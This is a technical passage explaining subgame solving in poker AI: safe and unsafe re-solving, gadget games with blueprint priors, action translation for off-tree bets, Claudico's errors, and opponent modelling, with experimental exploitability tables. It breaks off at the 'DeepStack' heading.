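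Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, describe what each player needs to track. The informed player can track the probability of each state given her actions so far, which is what an onlooker who knew her strategy would believe. The uninformed player cannot calculate this probability because he does not know her strategy. Instead, he tracks one number for each state, based on the payoff he would have accumulated so far if that were the true state.

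The theory behind this uses the *dual game*, which Bernard De Meyer introduced. In it, the informed player chooses the state herself, and a fixed number for that state is added to her payoff. Li and Shamma show that this number should start as minus the worst-case loss that the uninformed player's best strategy allows in that state. The max-margin gadget has the same form, since the opponent picks her hand and her payoff falls by a fixed amount for that hand.

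The repeated-game theory also has an advantage over poker programs because its values come from the game itself. Li and Shamma approximate these values by solving a shortened version of the game with linear programming, and the error shrinks exponentially as they add rounds. The gadgets usually take their values from a blueprint strategy, which may be poor.

In poker both players have private information, so each needs to record both a range for her own hands and a value for each hand her opponent could hold. *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) extends the duality results for games with one informed player to games where both players have private information.

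## Measured exploitability, and the blueprint's distribution as a prior

Safe solving guarantees that a program becomes no more exploitable than its blueprint, but it does not guarantee better play than unsafe solving. Safe solving has done better in some experiments and unsafe solving in others. Researchers can measure exploitability exactly only where they can compute a full best response. They cannot do this in no-limit hold'em, so most of the evidence comes from cut-down versions of poker.

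### Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets and a six-card deck (a jack, queen and king in each of two suits). Each player puts in one chip and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a public card, and a second round follows. A player who pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. The first round was the trunk, and each of its five betting sequences without a fold led to a subgame.

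They began with a strategy that was almost an exact equilibrium, exploitable by less than 2.5 × 10^−11 chips per hand. They recorded the value of every hand at the start of each subgame, deleted the strategy for the second round, and rebuilt it with each method. With the re-solving gadget, exploitability fell toward zero in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* iterations of CFR. With unsafe solving, it leveled off at about 0.080 chips per hand, or 8% of the ante, however long the solver ran. The ranges were correct to many decimal places, so this loss came from holding them fixed. Using the gadget took only about 0.1% more time.

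A second experiment started from a poor blueprint. Under its abstraction, a player holding a jack could not tell a queen on the board from a king, and a player holding a king could not tell a jack from a queen. The blueprint was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. The safe method solved the second round again without the abstraction and reduced this to 0.33 within 200 iterations and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000. With the unsafe method, exploitability stayed at 0.39. Burch and colleagues warn that this is close to the original 0.382 only by coincidence, because in other situations unsafe solving produced strategies that were less exploitable than the blueprint, or much more exploitable.

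In direct play against the original abstract strategy, unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more than safe solving. This was the best possible test for unsafe solving, since the opponent had played the first round as assumed. Even so, the gain was much smaller than the 0.10 to 0.16 that it gave up against a best response. Burch and colleagues recommend unsafe solving only to a player with reliable information about the opponent's earlier play.

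### Flop and turn hold'em

In 2017, Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in much larger games. Flop hold'em ends after the betting on the flop, and turn hold'em ends after the betting on the turn. Both allow only a few bet sizes, and the small and large versions of flop hold'em differ in how many they allow. Even so, a complete strategy for turn hold'em takes up 35 gigabytes.

For each game they computed three blueprints, which differed in how finely they grouped hands in the last round. The flop has 1,286,792 combinations of private and public cards to group, and the turn has 55,190,538. Once the last round's public cards were dealt, the program solved that round again without grouping hands. The table gives exploitability in mbb/h. The last column is for the re-solving gadget with estimated payoffs, gifts and randomized amounts for staying out.

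| Game | Hand groups | Blueprint | Unsafe | Re-solving | Max-margin | Estimates, gifts, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop | 200 | 88.69 | 14.68 | 60.16 | 30.05 | 10.21 |
| Small flop | 2,000 | 37.37 | 3.96 | 17.79 | 13.99 | 5.80 |
| Small flop | 30,000 | 9.13 | 0.55 | 5.41 | 4.34 | 2.26 |
| Large flop | 200 | 283.7 | 65.59 | 179.6 | 134.7 | 49.33 |
| Large flop | 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.22 | 101.7 | 77.89 | 38.52 |
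| Large flop | 30,000 | 41.41 | 396.8 | 23.11 | 19.50 | 9.84 |
| Turn | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 | 116.8 |
| Turn | 2,000 | 465.1 | 85.95 | 321.5 | 299.6 | 85.80 |
| Turn | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.34 | 251.8 | 234.4 | 72.59 |

In eight of the nine cases, unsafe solving left the program less exploitable than re-solving did, by a factor of between 2.7 and 9.8. In the ninth, large flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, it raised exploitability from 41.41 to 396.8 mbb/h, more than half of what a player loses by folding every hand. The 30,000-group blueprint was the least exploitable of the three for that game before solving. The 2,000-group blueprint was four times as exploitable, but unsafe solving reduced its exploitability to 38.22 mbb/h. A designer who used unsafe solving and replaced the 2,000-group blueprint with the 30,000-group one would therefore have made the program about ten times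 as exploitable. In full no-limit hold'em, the designer could not have computed the best response needed to detect this.

The method in the last column beat unsafe solving in six cases and practically tied it in a seventh. It clearly lost only in small flop hold'em with the two finer blueprints. It has no safety guarantee, but it did no worse than the blueprint in any of the nine cases. Randomizing the payoffs mattered most in the case where unsafe solving failed. Exploitability there was 30.09 with estimates alone, worse than plain re-solving, and randomizing them lowered it to 10.54. In small flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, however, randomizing raised exploitability from 2.42 to 3.43.

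Gifts, by contrast, hardly helped when the program divided them safely among the subgames. In turn hold'em with 20,000 groups, they lowered the exploitability of max-margin solving only from 234.4 to 233.5. When Brown and Sandholm stopped dividing the gifts, exploitability fell to 175.5, though this weakens the guarantee. In one flop game, multiplying the gifts by about 1,000 worked best, and multiplying them by 100,000 was worse than using none.

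Another experiment let the opponent bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the program's blueprint, and the program solved the rest of the game whenever this happened. The older practice of treating the bet as one of the blueprint's sizes left the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/h. Max-margin solving with gifts, a safe method, reduced this to 119.1, and unsafe solving reduced it to 148.3. These last two figures are not directly comparable because the methods started at different points. Unsafe solving has to begin one decision earlier, since the blueprint gives the unexpected bet no probability. When the max-margin method also began there, it left the program exploitable for 149.2.

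### Why a better blueprint can make unsafe solving worse

A blueprint from a coarse abstraction has many mistakes in the endgame, and an unsafe solver is free to correct all of them. With a poor blueprint, the re-solving gadget's conditions are easy to satisfy, but they can still rule out real improvements, as they did for the caller in the river example.

As the blueprint improves, the loss from a fixed belief does not shrink in the same way. It depends on how many replies do almost equally well against the assumed range, and near equilibrium many do, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. The first Leduc experiment is the extreme case, since its blueprint had no mistakes left to correct.

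This is only a tendency. In small flop hold'em, unsafe solving worked best with the best blueprint, and in Leduc it did not improve a poor one. Betting inside the endgame probably explains some of the difference, because it lets an opponent punish bad replies that the solver would otherwise treat as ties. Brown and Sandholm cite the 396.8 result to show how variable the method is, but do not explain why it happened in that game.

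### Solutions that are equal only in the gadget

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, which Ondřej Kubíček, Viliam Lisý and Tuomas Sandholm published in January 2026, examines the gadget game as a source of weakness in safe solving. A gadget game typically has infinitely many equilibria. They all have the same value in the gadget game, but some are much more exploitable than others when the program uses them in the full game.

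Coin Toss shows how this happens. Any probability of guessing heads from ½ to ¾ solves the re-solving gadget, and the resulting exploitability runs from 25 to 50 cents. If Player 2 guesses heads 60% of the time, Player 1 does better in the gadget by taking the fixed payment, whichever side the coin landed on. He then never has to guess, so 60% solves the gadget as well as any other probability in the range. The real game has no such payment, so she will play on and his guess will matter.

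Solutions to the same gadget can range from an exact equilibrium strategy to one that doesn't improve on the blueprint at all. In one of the paper's examples, the blueprint is exploitable by 4/9 of a point, yet both it and an exact equilibrium strategy solve the gadget. Such differences may also explain why the safe method in Leduc fluctuated between 0.23 and 0.29 instead of settling.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, point out that an equilibrium strategy guarantees very little in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. If an opponent reaches one of these parts by mistake, the strategy may let her recover everything the mistake lost her. This problem is older than gadget games. Reinhard Selten's classic remedy is to assume that players' hands tremble, so every action has a small minimum probability and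 play can reach every part of the game. The solution is the limit as those minimums go to zero.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm need trembles only at the decisions that the gadget adds. They choose a prior that gives each action there a positive probability, and require the opponent to take each action with at least ε times its prior probability. A *gadget game sequential equilibrium* is a limit of the gadget's equilibria under this constraint as ε goes to zero. Each path through the gadget contains only one added decision, so the method avoids much of the numerical trouble of multiplying many tiny probabilities.

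They also prove that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, some gadget game sequential equilibrium holds each of the opponent's hands to a value at least as low. Restricting the search to these sequential equilibria therefore excludes no better solution. Which one the solver finds depends on the prior.

### The blueprint's range as a tie-breaker

The prior is the range that unsafe solving would assume. The opponent's minimum probability of entering with a hand is proportional to the blueprint's reach probability for that hand, with a floor of 10^−3 for hands the blueprint would never play this way.

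Let *r̄ᵢ* again be the blueprint's weight for hand *i*, *Vᵢ*(σ) what the opponent can earn with it against σ, and *wᵢ* what she could earn against the blueprint. With the re-solving gadget, the solver in effect looks for

min over σ of Σ *r̄ᵢ* *Vᵢ*(σ), subject to *Vᵢ*(σ) ≤ *wᵢ* for every *i*.

The program minimizes the same sum as unsafe solving, subject to the constraints of safe solving. If the blueprint's range is wrong, the program may choose a poor solution, but that solution will still be safe.

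In Coin Toss, the blueprint's belief of 0.6 led unsafe solving to always guess heads. The new method raises the probability of guessing heads only to ¾, the most the constraint allows, and drops the pointless forfeits. Its exploitability is 50 cents, the same as the blueprint's and the highest the gadget permits. The prior was misleading because Player 1's best response is to play on only with tails. A prior with more weight on tails would have led to a ½ probability of guessing heads and an exploitability of 25 cents.

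A prior cannot help when the constraints allow only one strategy. For example, if the blueprint always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is the only strategy that keeps the value of each of the opponent's three throws at or below its blueprint value. Both the re-solving and max-margin gadgets return this strategy, although paper beats it every time.

The poker program DeepStack had already put an estimated range into a gadget in 2017, mainly for speed. CFR needs many iterations to determine which hands the opponent would enter with, so Moravčík and colleagues used the estimate to reduce that work on the first decision of each betting round, where the tree is largest. If the opponent had already acted in that round, the gadget dealt her a hand from a mixture weighted 90% to her estimated range and 10% to a uniform one. She could still stay out, and every hand remained possible,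 so the safety guarantee held. If DeepStack acted first, the opponent could only have checked or called since the last estimate, so the estimate was more trustworthy. The gadget then forced her into the subgame 90% of the time with a hand from the estimated range, which gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong. According to the 2026 paper, DeepStack's method does not, in general, lead to a gadget game sequential equilibrium.

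### The change to CFR

Farina and colleagues supplied the technique for building minimum probabilities into CFR. At each added decision, an iteration now runs as follows:

1. CFR computes its mix of entering and staying out from the positive regrets, as usual.
2. The program multiplies this mix by 1 − ε and adds ε times the prior. If CFR would never enter with a hand whose prior probability of entering is 0.9, and ε is 0.001, the opponent enters with it 0.09% of the time.
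3. The program computes values with the adjusted mix, and converts the regrets back so that they measure the choice CFR made in the first step.

In matrix form, the second step multiplies the mix by (1 − ε)*I* + ε*P*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *P* contains the prior. The third step multiplies the regrets by the transpose of that matrix. The rest of CFR is unchanged. An iteration takes about as long as before, but the solver may need more iterations because hands that enter so rarely have little influence on the strategy at first.

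The linear program changes even less. Its objective already weights the value of each of the opponent's positions, and the new version adds ε times the prior to those weights. If the solution is still optimal when ε is set to zero, it is the desired equilibrium. Otherwise the solver runs again with a smaller ε.

### Tests in three small games

The three researchers tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a small version of Liar's dice (a bidding game with hidden dice) and five-card Goofspiel, in which both players hold cards numbered 1 to 5 and secretly bid one for each prize card. In this version, players learn who won each prize but not what the other player bid. For each game, the researchers took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated another 20 at random. They then solved the subgames with ε = 10^−3 and 5,000 iterations, running each gadget with no prior, with a uniform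 prior and with the blueprint's prior.

A prior never raised exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than 50% compared with ordinary CFR or linear programming. It helped the re-solving gadget more than max-margin. Without a prior, max-margin often did better than re-solving, as earlier work had found, but with one, re-solving did better in Leduc. This fits how max-margin works, since the program's strategy leans toward the hand against which it improves least on the blueprint, whatever probability the prior gives that hand.

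Unsafe solving again did well with poor blueprints and worse as the blueprints improved. Re-solving with the blueprint's distribution as a prior matched unsafe solving when the blueprints were poor, and kept its safety guarantee when they were better. Even when CFR was stopped early, the results with the prior were no worse than without it.

The paper also compares the methods in head-to-head play in slightly larger games, where the solver looked only one move ahead and used a learned estimate of what would follow. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and poorly in Liar's dice, while max-margin did the opposite. Re-solving with the blueprint's prior did well in both. These games are all tiny compared with hold'em, and the paper leaves tests in full-size poker to future work. It also does not combine the prior with gifts, which were part of the strongest method in the 2017 tables.

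### Holding unsafe solving near the blueprint

A program can also keep the Bayes'-rule range and limit how far the solution moves from the blueprint. In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues did this with policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a neural network in small steps toward actions that do well in sampled play. Their method subtracts a penalty from the program's winnings. The penalty is η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the program's strategy is from a target strategy. In ordinary training, the target follows the strategy as it improves, but Kubicek and colleagues kept it fixed at the blueprint.

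Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the blueprint has the opponent throw paper 34% of the time and rock and scissors 33% each, and has the program throw all three equally often. Against this opponent, scissors gains an average of 0.01 per game, rock loses 0.01, and paper breaks even. The best strategy under the penalty multiplies the program's blueprint probability for each throw by *e* to the power of that throw's gain divided by η, then rescales. With η = 0.2, the program throws scissors 35.0% of the time, paper 33.3% and rock 31.7%, and its exploitability is about 0.017. Without the penalty it would always throw scissors, with an exploitability of 1. If the target were moved to the new strategy after each solve, the factors would multiply, and after 50 such moves the program would throw scissors 92% of the time.

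The paper proves a bound for solving a whole game in this way. If the target strategies have exploitability ε and *R* is the largest payoff, the new strategies are exploitable by at most

ε + *R* √(4ε/η).

The bound shrinks as the blueprint improves, which helps because unsafe solving is otherwise most dangerous when the blueprint is strong. But the bound is loose. It is 0.46 when ε = 0.01, η = 0.2 and payoffs are at most 1. In a subgame with a fixed range, it also limits only what the opponent can gain inside the subgame, and exploitability in the full game can rise by more. Kubicek and colleagues argue that a strong blueprint usually has low exploitability within each subgame, so in practice the strategy changes little.

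Their experiments support this for simple games. In rock-paper-scissors and biased matching pennies, starting from blueprints with exploitability below 0.02, the strategy drifted toward a best response when the target moved. When the target was fixed, it stayed near equilibrium, though weaker penalties let it move further. The re-solving gadget first raised exploitability, because the network that determines whether the opponent enters starts out random. Exploitability then settled slightly above the blueprint's.

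In Goofspiel, Leduc and a tiny version of Battleship, every method improved on a weak blueprint, and the gadget did so most. This reverses the pattern of the 2017 tables, partly because the fixed target holds unsafe solving back when there is a lot to correct. The learning method also tends to give every action some probability, which has a similar effect to a prior. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget made the program slightly more exploitable, even with extra time. Its guarantee applies only to an exact solution, and a few seconds of learning from noisy samples does not produce one.

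For larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, only results against the blueprint could be measured, with both sides getting the same extra computing time. Solving during play won more than 80% of games in Battleship, and unsafe solving often did better than the gadget. The opponents in these matches could not learn and exploit the program's assumptions, so the results cannot reveal the kind of weakness that made unsafe solving lose 396.8 mbb/h in flop hold'em.

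## Earlier actions that the assumed strategy would not have taken

Bayes' rule divides each hand's weight by the total weight of all hands. If the blueprint would not have made the opponent's bet with any hand, that total is zero and the range is undefined. If the blueprint would have made the bet with only a few hands, the range consists entirely of those hands. Both happen regularly in no-limit poker, where an opponent can bet any number of chips but a blueprint contains only a few bet sizes.

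### Bets that an equilibrium player never makes

An action can have zero probability even when the blueprint contains it and is an exact equilibrium. In the river example, suppose half of Player 1's hands are unbeatable and she can bet 1 or 2 into a pot of 1. In equilibrium she bets 2 with every unbeatable hand and two thirds of her weak ones, and checks the rest. This strategy never bets 1, so if she does bet 1, Player 2 cannot use it to work out what she holds.

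Game theorists usually deal with this by assuming that players make mistakes with small probability, as Selten did. David Kreps and Robert Wilson applied the idea to beliefs when they proposed *sequential equilibrium* in 1982. In a sequential equilibrium, the belief at a position that equilibrium play never reaches is the limit of what Bayes' rule gives as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero, and each player must play optimally given that belief. Suppose Player 1 mistakenly bets 1 with probability 2ε when she is strong and ε when she is weak. Bayes' rule then gives a strong hand a probability of 2ε/(2ε + ε) = ⅔, however small ε is.

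The definition does not fix how likely each mistake is, but here only a belief of ⅔ fits an equilibrium. At ½, for instance, Player 2 would always call, so Player 1 would do better betting 1 than 2 with her strong hands. At ⅔, calling and folding earn him the same, so the belief does not determine his reply. Any calling probability in the range given earlier, from ½ to ⅔, therefore remains possible, and *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* proves that four solution concepts based on small mistakes do not narrow this range.

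The paper proposes assuming only the mistake that Player 2 has seen. Player 1 must bet 1 with some tiny total probability, but she may choose which hands to bet, and she picks those that lose the least. If Player 2 calls with probability *c*, a strong hand earns 1 + *c* instead of the 5/3 that a bet of 2 would earn, a loss of ⅔ − *c*. A weak hand earns 1 − 2*c* instead of 0, a loss of 2*c* − 1. Player 2 makes the smaller loss as large as possible by calling 5/9 of the time, which makes both losses 1/9. Finding this reply adds only one variable to the usual linear program.

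Poker programs also assume small mistakes, but their designers choose the sizes, as with the floor of 0.001 in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* and the uniform distribution in DeepStack's gadget. Such a floor matters most after unusual betting. Suppose 20 river hands each have a reach probability of 0.05 and the other 1,061 have zero. Raising the zeros to 0.001 gives those 1,061 hands a total weight of 1.061, compared with 1 for the first 20, so more than half of the range is hands that the blueprint would never play this way. If every hand has zero probability, the floor gives a uniform range, which ignores the betting.

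### Ranges that shrink to a few hands

A range can also be too narrow without being empty. In the 2015 sample hand, the program's cards had zero equity against the opponent's range because the blueprint would never have played the opponent's side that way with a worse hand. An opponent who did have a worse hand could have bluffed with it or checked it down against a program that assigned that hand zero probability.

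*Purification* makes such gaps more common. A purified strategy always takes the most likely action instead of mixing. Ganzfried and Sandholm purified nearly all the play of the program they added their solver to. If a program also computes ranges from purified strategies, it assumes that a player never takes an action with a given hand if another action is even slightly more likely.

In the earlier worked example, the player bet the turn 90% of the time with strong hands, 30% with medium hands and 50% with weak hands. If the player bet weak hands 45% of the time instead, purification would remove both the weak and medium hands, leaving only strong hands in the range after a turn bet. Without purification, strong hands would make up about half of that range. A solver given the purified range would fold anything that could not beat a strong hand, so an opponent could bluff it at will.

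Claudico rounded small probabilities, a milder form of purification, and used a higher cutoff in later rounds, where the blueprint had converged less well. The rounding did not shrink Claudico's ranges, because they were computed from the unrounded probabilities.

### Bets missing from the blueprint

A player with 20,000 chips can choose among almost 20,000 bet sizes. Any size that the blueprint lacks is an *off-tree action*. The older way to handle one is *action translation*, which treats the bet as a nearby size that the blueprint contains. The program looks up its reply to that size. It also computes the opponent's range from the blueprint's probabilities for that size, which avoids dividing by zero.

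Claudico used the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*. With all bets measured as fractions of the pot, a bet *x* between two blueprint sizes *A* and *B* counts as *A* with probability

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)],

and otherwise as *B*. Ganzfried's example is a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, when the nearest options are a check and a quarter-pot bet. The formula gives (0.05 × 1)/(0.25 × 1.2) = ⅙, so the program treats one such bet in six as a check.

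The formula comes from simplified poker games like the river example, where the correct calling probability against a bet of *x* is 1/(1 + *x*), and it keeps that probability right on average. For instance, it treats a bet of 0.75 between sizes of 0.5 and 1 as the smaller size 3/7 of the time. The program calls ⅔ of the time against 0.5 and half the time against 1, which averages to 4/7, exactly 1/1.75. Translation can therefore work well if the bet is the last decision of the hand, but if play continues, the program may have the wrong pot size.

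Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a pot of 5,000 with 17,500 left in each stack, and a blueprint that allows bets of 5,000 and 17,500. The opponent bets 10,000, which the pseudo-harmonic mapping would treat as 5,000 40% of the time. If the program treats the bet as 5,000 and calls, it continues as if the pot were 15,000 and each player had 12,500 left, when the pot is actually 25,000 and each player has 7,500 left.

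If the opponent now bets all her chips, the bet is 0.3 of the pot, and by the simple river formula the program should call 77% of the time. The program instead responds as if the bet were 0.83 of the pot and calls 55% of the time, so she gains about 7,300 chips on average by bluffing with a worthless hand.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's endgame solver takes the true pot and stacks as input, so it corrects this error on the river. They write that the solver handles the off-tree problem "completely", but the ranges still come from the blueprint's probabilities for a bet of 5,000. A player who bets twice the pot should hold different hands from one who bets the pot. In the river example, strong hands make up ⅔ of the correct range for a pot-sized bet and ⅗ for a bet twice as large. An opponent who knows how the program translates her bets can greatly increase the difference by choosing which hands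 to bet 10,000 with.

### Claudico's mistakes

In one hand of the 2015 match, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and mistakenly folded before the flop after putting in about half of its 20,000 chips. Calling would have been profitable with about a one-in-four chance of winning, and Claudico had a one-in-three chance against the opponent's pair of nines. It had the wrong pot size because translation had mapped the opponent's raise to a smaller one, so it was using a strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000.

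In another hand, Claudico folded top pair and a flush draw to an all-in bet on the turn after putting in about three quarters of its chips. The opponent had raised on the flop by slightly less than the smallest raise in the blueprint. The mapping treated a raise of that size as a call only about 3% of the time, but it did so here, and from then on Claudico assumed a pot that was far too small.

Ganzfried went through the logs of both hands with Doug Polk, who agreed that the folds were reasonable for the pots Claudico had recorded. Polk considered this the program's biggest weakness. The endgame solver could not help, because it ran only on the river. Some programs from the University of Alberta tried to correct the pot by making an extra bet, but that bet can be a bad one.

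More closely spaced bet sizes would make these errors smaller, but the blueprint can include only a limited number of sizes. Ganzfried also warns that even rare mistakes of this kind add up against people who look for them.

A third hand revealed a different flaw, in the solver itself. Claudico bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with three spades on the board and no spade in its hand. Holding a spade would have made an opponent's flush less likely, but Claudico's solver grouped hands by equity, so it treated worthless hands with and without a spade alike. The team removed the largest bets partway through the match, though another opponent, Dong Kim, later told Ganzfried that those bets had been profitable.

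### Solving again after an unexpected bet

Instead of translating an off-tree bet, a program can add it to the game and solve for a reply. Brown and Sandholm call this *nested* subgame solving, because the program can do it again each time the opponent makes another such bet. They describe two methods, one that solves a subgame starting before the bet and one that solves a subgame starting after it.

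The method that takes less computation starts a new subgame just after the bet and includes every hand the opponent might hold. With each hand, she can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff, as in the re-solving gadget. The method needs no probability for the bet, but it does need these payoffs, and the blueprint has no value for a bet it does not contain. For each hand, Brown and Sandholm use the most she could have earned by choosing one of the blueprint's bet sizes instead. If those sizes include a few nearly optimal ones, this should be close to what she could earn under correct play. The new strategy then becomes part of the blueprint. The method has no safety guarantee because the payoffs are estimates.

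The method that needs more computation starts at the decision where she made the bet and adds the bet to her options. The program must also solve for its replies to all her other actions. If the unexpected bet is the first action of the hand, the program must solve the whole game again.

Unsafe solving can use only the method that takes more computation, which starts before the new bet, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero just after it. Before the bet, the opponent has taken only actions that the blueprint contains, so Bayes' rule works, and the solver computes how often she would make the new bet with each hand. That frequency may be zero for every hand, as it is for Player 1's bet of 1 in the river example. The solution then only loosely determines the program's reply, and the program still has no reliable way to infer her hand.

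In Brown and Sandholm's flop hold'em test, translation left the program 10 to 12 times as exploitable as the nested variants did. The game grouped no hands, so the missing bet size alone accounts for the gap. Dropping translation mattered far more than the choice between variants. They used the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes as the least exploitable known way to answer such bets without computing during play.

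### Using a program's own range against it

Measuring how much translation loses in full hold'em requires an opponent that finds the program's weaknesses. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces one, the *local best response*, which computes the program's range by Bayes' rule. Endgame solvers use the same formula with an assumed strategy, but the local best response uses the program's actual strategy, so the range it computes is exact.

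The method then compares its options, assuming that nobody bets again after its next action. Let *P* be the pot, *k* the cost of calling and *w* the chance of winning against the range. Calling is worth *wP* − (1 − *w*)*k*. If the method raises by *a* more, the program folds with some probability *f*, and the method has a chance *w*′ of beating the hands that remain. The raise is worth

*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*′(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*′)(*k* + *a*)].

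If no option is worth more than zero, the method folds. Since it plays legal poker, it cannot win more on average than a true best response, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested several programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 computer competition. They also tested one that did not group cards but could only fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, with stacks half the usual size. The table gives the method's winnings in mbb/h.

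| Options for the local best response | Slumbot | Act1 | No card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The last column shows the effect of translation alone. A full best response limited to the program's own bet sizes would win 90 mbb/h. With other sizes, the local method won at least 2,403. Choosing randomly between nearby sizes, as Claudico did, reduced this only to about 1,981. Slumbot lost over 4,000 mbb/h to pot-sized and all-in bets, even though its blueprint almost certainly contained them. Lisý and Bowling conclude that grouping cards hurt such programs more than leaving out bets did.

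A low score in this test is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit, since the method lost 536 mbb/h to a program that a full best response could beat. The method is also greedy. Against one program, it won 619 mbb/h when it bet from the first round and 5,062 mbb/h when it waited until the last two rounds to bet.

### Learning how the actual opponent plays

Against a real opponent, a program has to estimate her strategy from earlier hands. In the river example, suppose 40% of Player 1's hands are strong and she bets every hand. An equilibrium caller calls half the time and holds her to an average of 0.6 pots. A caller who knows she bets every hand always calls, which holds her to 0.2. But if she notices and stops bluffing while he still always calls, her strong hands earn 2 pots each and she averages 0.8. Compared with equilibrium calling, always calling therefore gains him 0.4 pots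 per hand while she bets everything and loses him 0.2 once she adapts.

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) applies Bayes' rule to whole strategies instead of the opponent's possible cards. The program starts with a probability distribution over strategies the opponent might use and updates it after every hand played. If the hand ends in a showdown, her cards are visible, and the program multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability that the strategy gives to her actions with those cards. If someone folds, her cards stay hidden, so the program uses the sum of that probability over every hand she could have held. This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule when a program computes her range.

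An experiment in Leduc hold'em used 1,000 candidate strategies sampled from a distribution and 200 hands against each opponent. The program could respond to the weighted mixture of candidates, to the likeliest one, or to one drawn at random by weight. All three methods exploited opponents drawn from the same distribution as the candidates, which is the easiest case. Against an equilibrium player, one candidate had far more weight than the others within 20 hands, although 1,000 samples are unlikely to include the opponent's exact strategy.

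An older program that relied on counted frequencies could make a worse mistake by concluding that its opponent always had the winning hand and starting to fold. It then saw no more of her cards, so it could not correct the mistake.

Southey and colleagues assume that the opponent's strategy never changes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to model even fixed opponents accurately in small games. Because the opponent's cards are hidden, a program cannot simply count how often the opponent takes each action with each hand.

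A *restricted Nash response* limits the damage from a bad model. The program solves a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as she likes. At *p* = 0 this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 a best response to the model. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found that against one strongly flawed opponent in Leduc, setting *p* = ½ captured 46% of the possible gain and was only 6% as exploitable as a best response.

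Their program changes its strategy only after the opponent's action frequencies differ clearly from equilibrium, and it then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. Before using a new strategy, it computes a best response to that strategy in the full game and rejects the strategy if it is exploitable for more than 0.15 chips per hand. Over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, the program gained 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play, out of a possible 1.169. Playing a full best response to the same opponent model half the time gained slightly more, 0.227, but was sometimes exploitable for 2.04.

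They also tested an opponent that first showed an obvious weakness and then switched to a best response. The program lost 1.25 chips per hand without the exploitability limit and 0.009 with it. The limit requires computing an exact best response, which takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc and is infeasible in no-limit hold'em.

Evidence also comes in slowly. Li and Huang estimate that a program needs around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands of Leduc supply only tens of observations for each type of situation. Against 12 opponents that spread small mistakes over all their decisions, the program found enough evidence to act against one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

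## Updating the distributions through a whole hand of poker

A program that solves only the river can take its ranges from the blueprint, because it followed the blueprint until then. If it also solves the flop and the turn, it stops following the blueprint on the flop. To update its ranges by Bayes' rule, it then needs the strategy it actually used in each round, for every hand it might have held.

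### One update over two rounds

Take the player with 20 strong, 50 medium and 30 weak combinations from the earlier worked example, and let the program play his hand. It solves the flop and calls a bet. It then solves the turn, starting from the range that the flop solution left it with, and bets. Suppose the two solutions give these probabilities:

| Hands | Combinations | Calls the flop | Weight | Bets the turn | Weight | Range | Range from the blueprint |
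|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Weak | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

When the river card appears, the program deletes every hand that contains it and rescales the rest. (The next paragraph ignores this small change.)

Suppose the program now bets the pot with its strong hands and should have one bluff for every two of them, so its 18 strong hands call for 9 bluffs. If it used the blueprint's range by mistake, it would count only 7.5 weak hands, fewer than the 9 it needs, and bluff with all of them. It really has 12 weak hands, so it would bluff too often. An opponent whose hand beats only the bluffs would then gain a fifth of the pot per call on average instead of breaking even.

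The program needs the whole table even though it holds only one hand, because the next update uses every row.

The program has no such table for the opponent, because it does not know her strategy. It can use the strategy that its own solver computed for her, or it can store how much each of her hands could earn, in which case it does not need her range. Four well-known programs, DeepStack, Libratus and Modicum for two-player hold'em and Pluribus for six-player hold'em, divide the work as follows.

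| Program | Its own hands | Opponents' hands | Beyond the part it solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Range | One value per hand | A neural network estimates each hand's value |
| Libratus | Range | Range at the start of the turn, then one value per hand | Nothing is left, since it solves to the end |
| Modicum | Range | Range until the start of the turn, then one value per hand | The opponent picks one of several strategies |
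| Pluribus | Range | A range for each opponent | Every player picks one of four strategies |

### DeepStack

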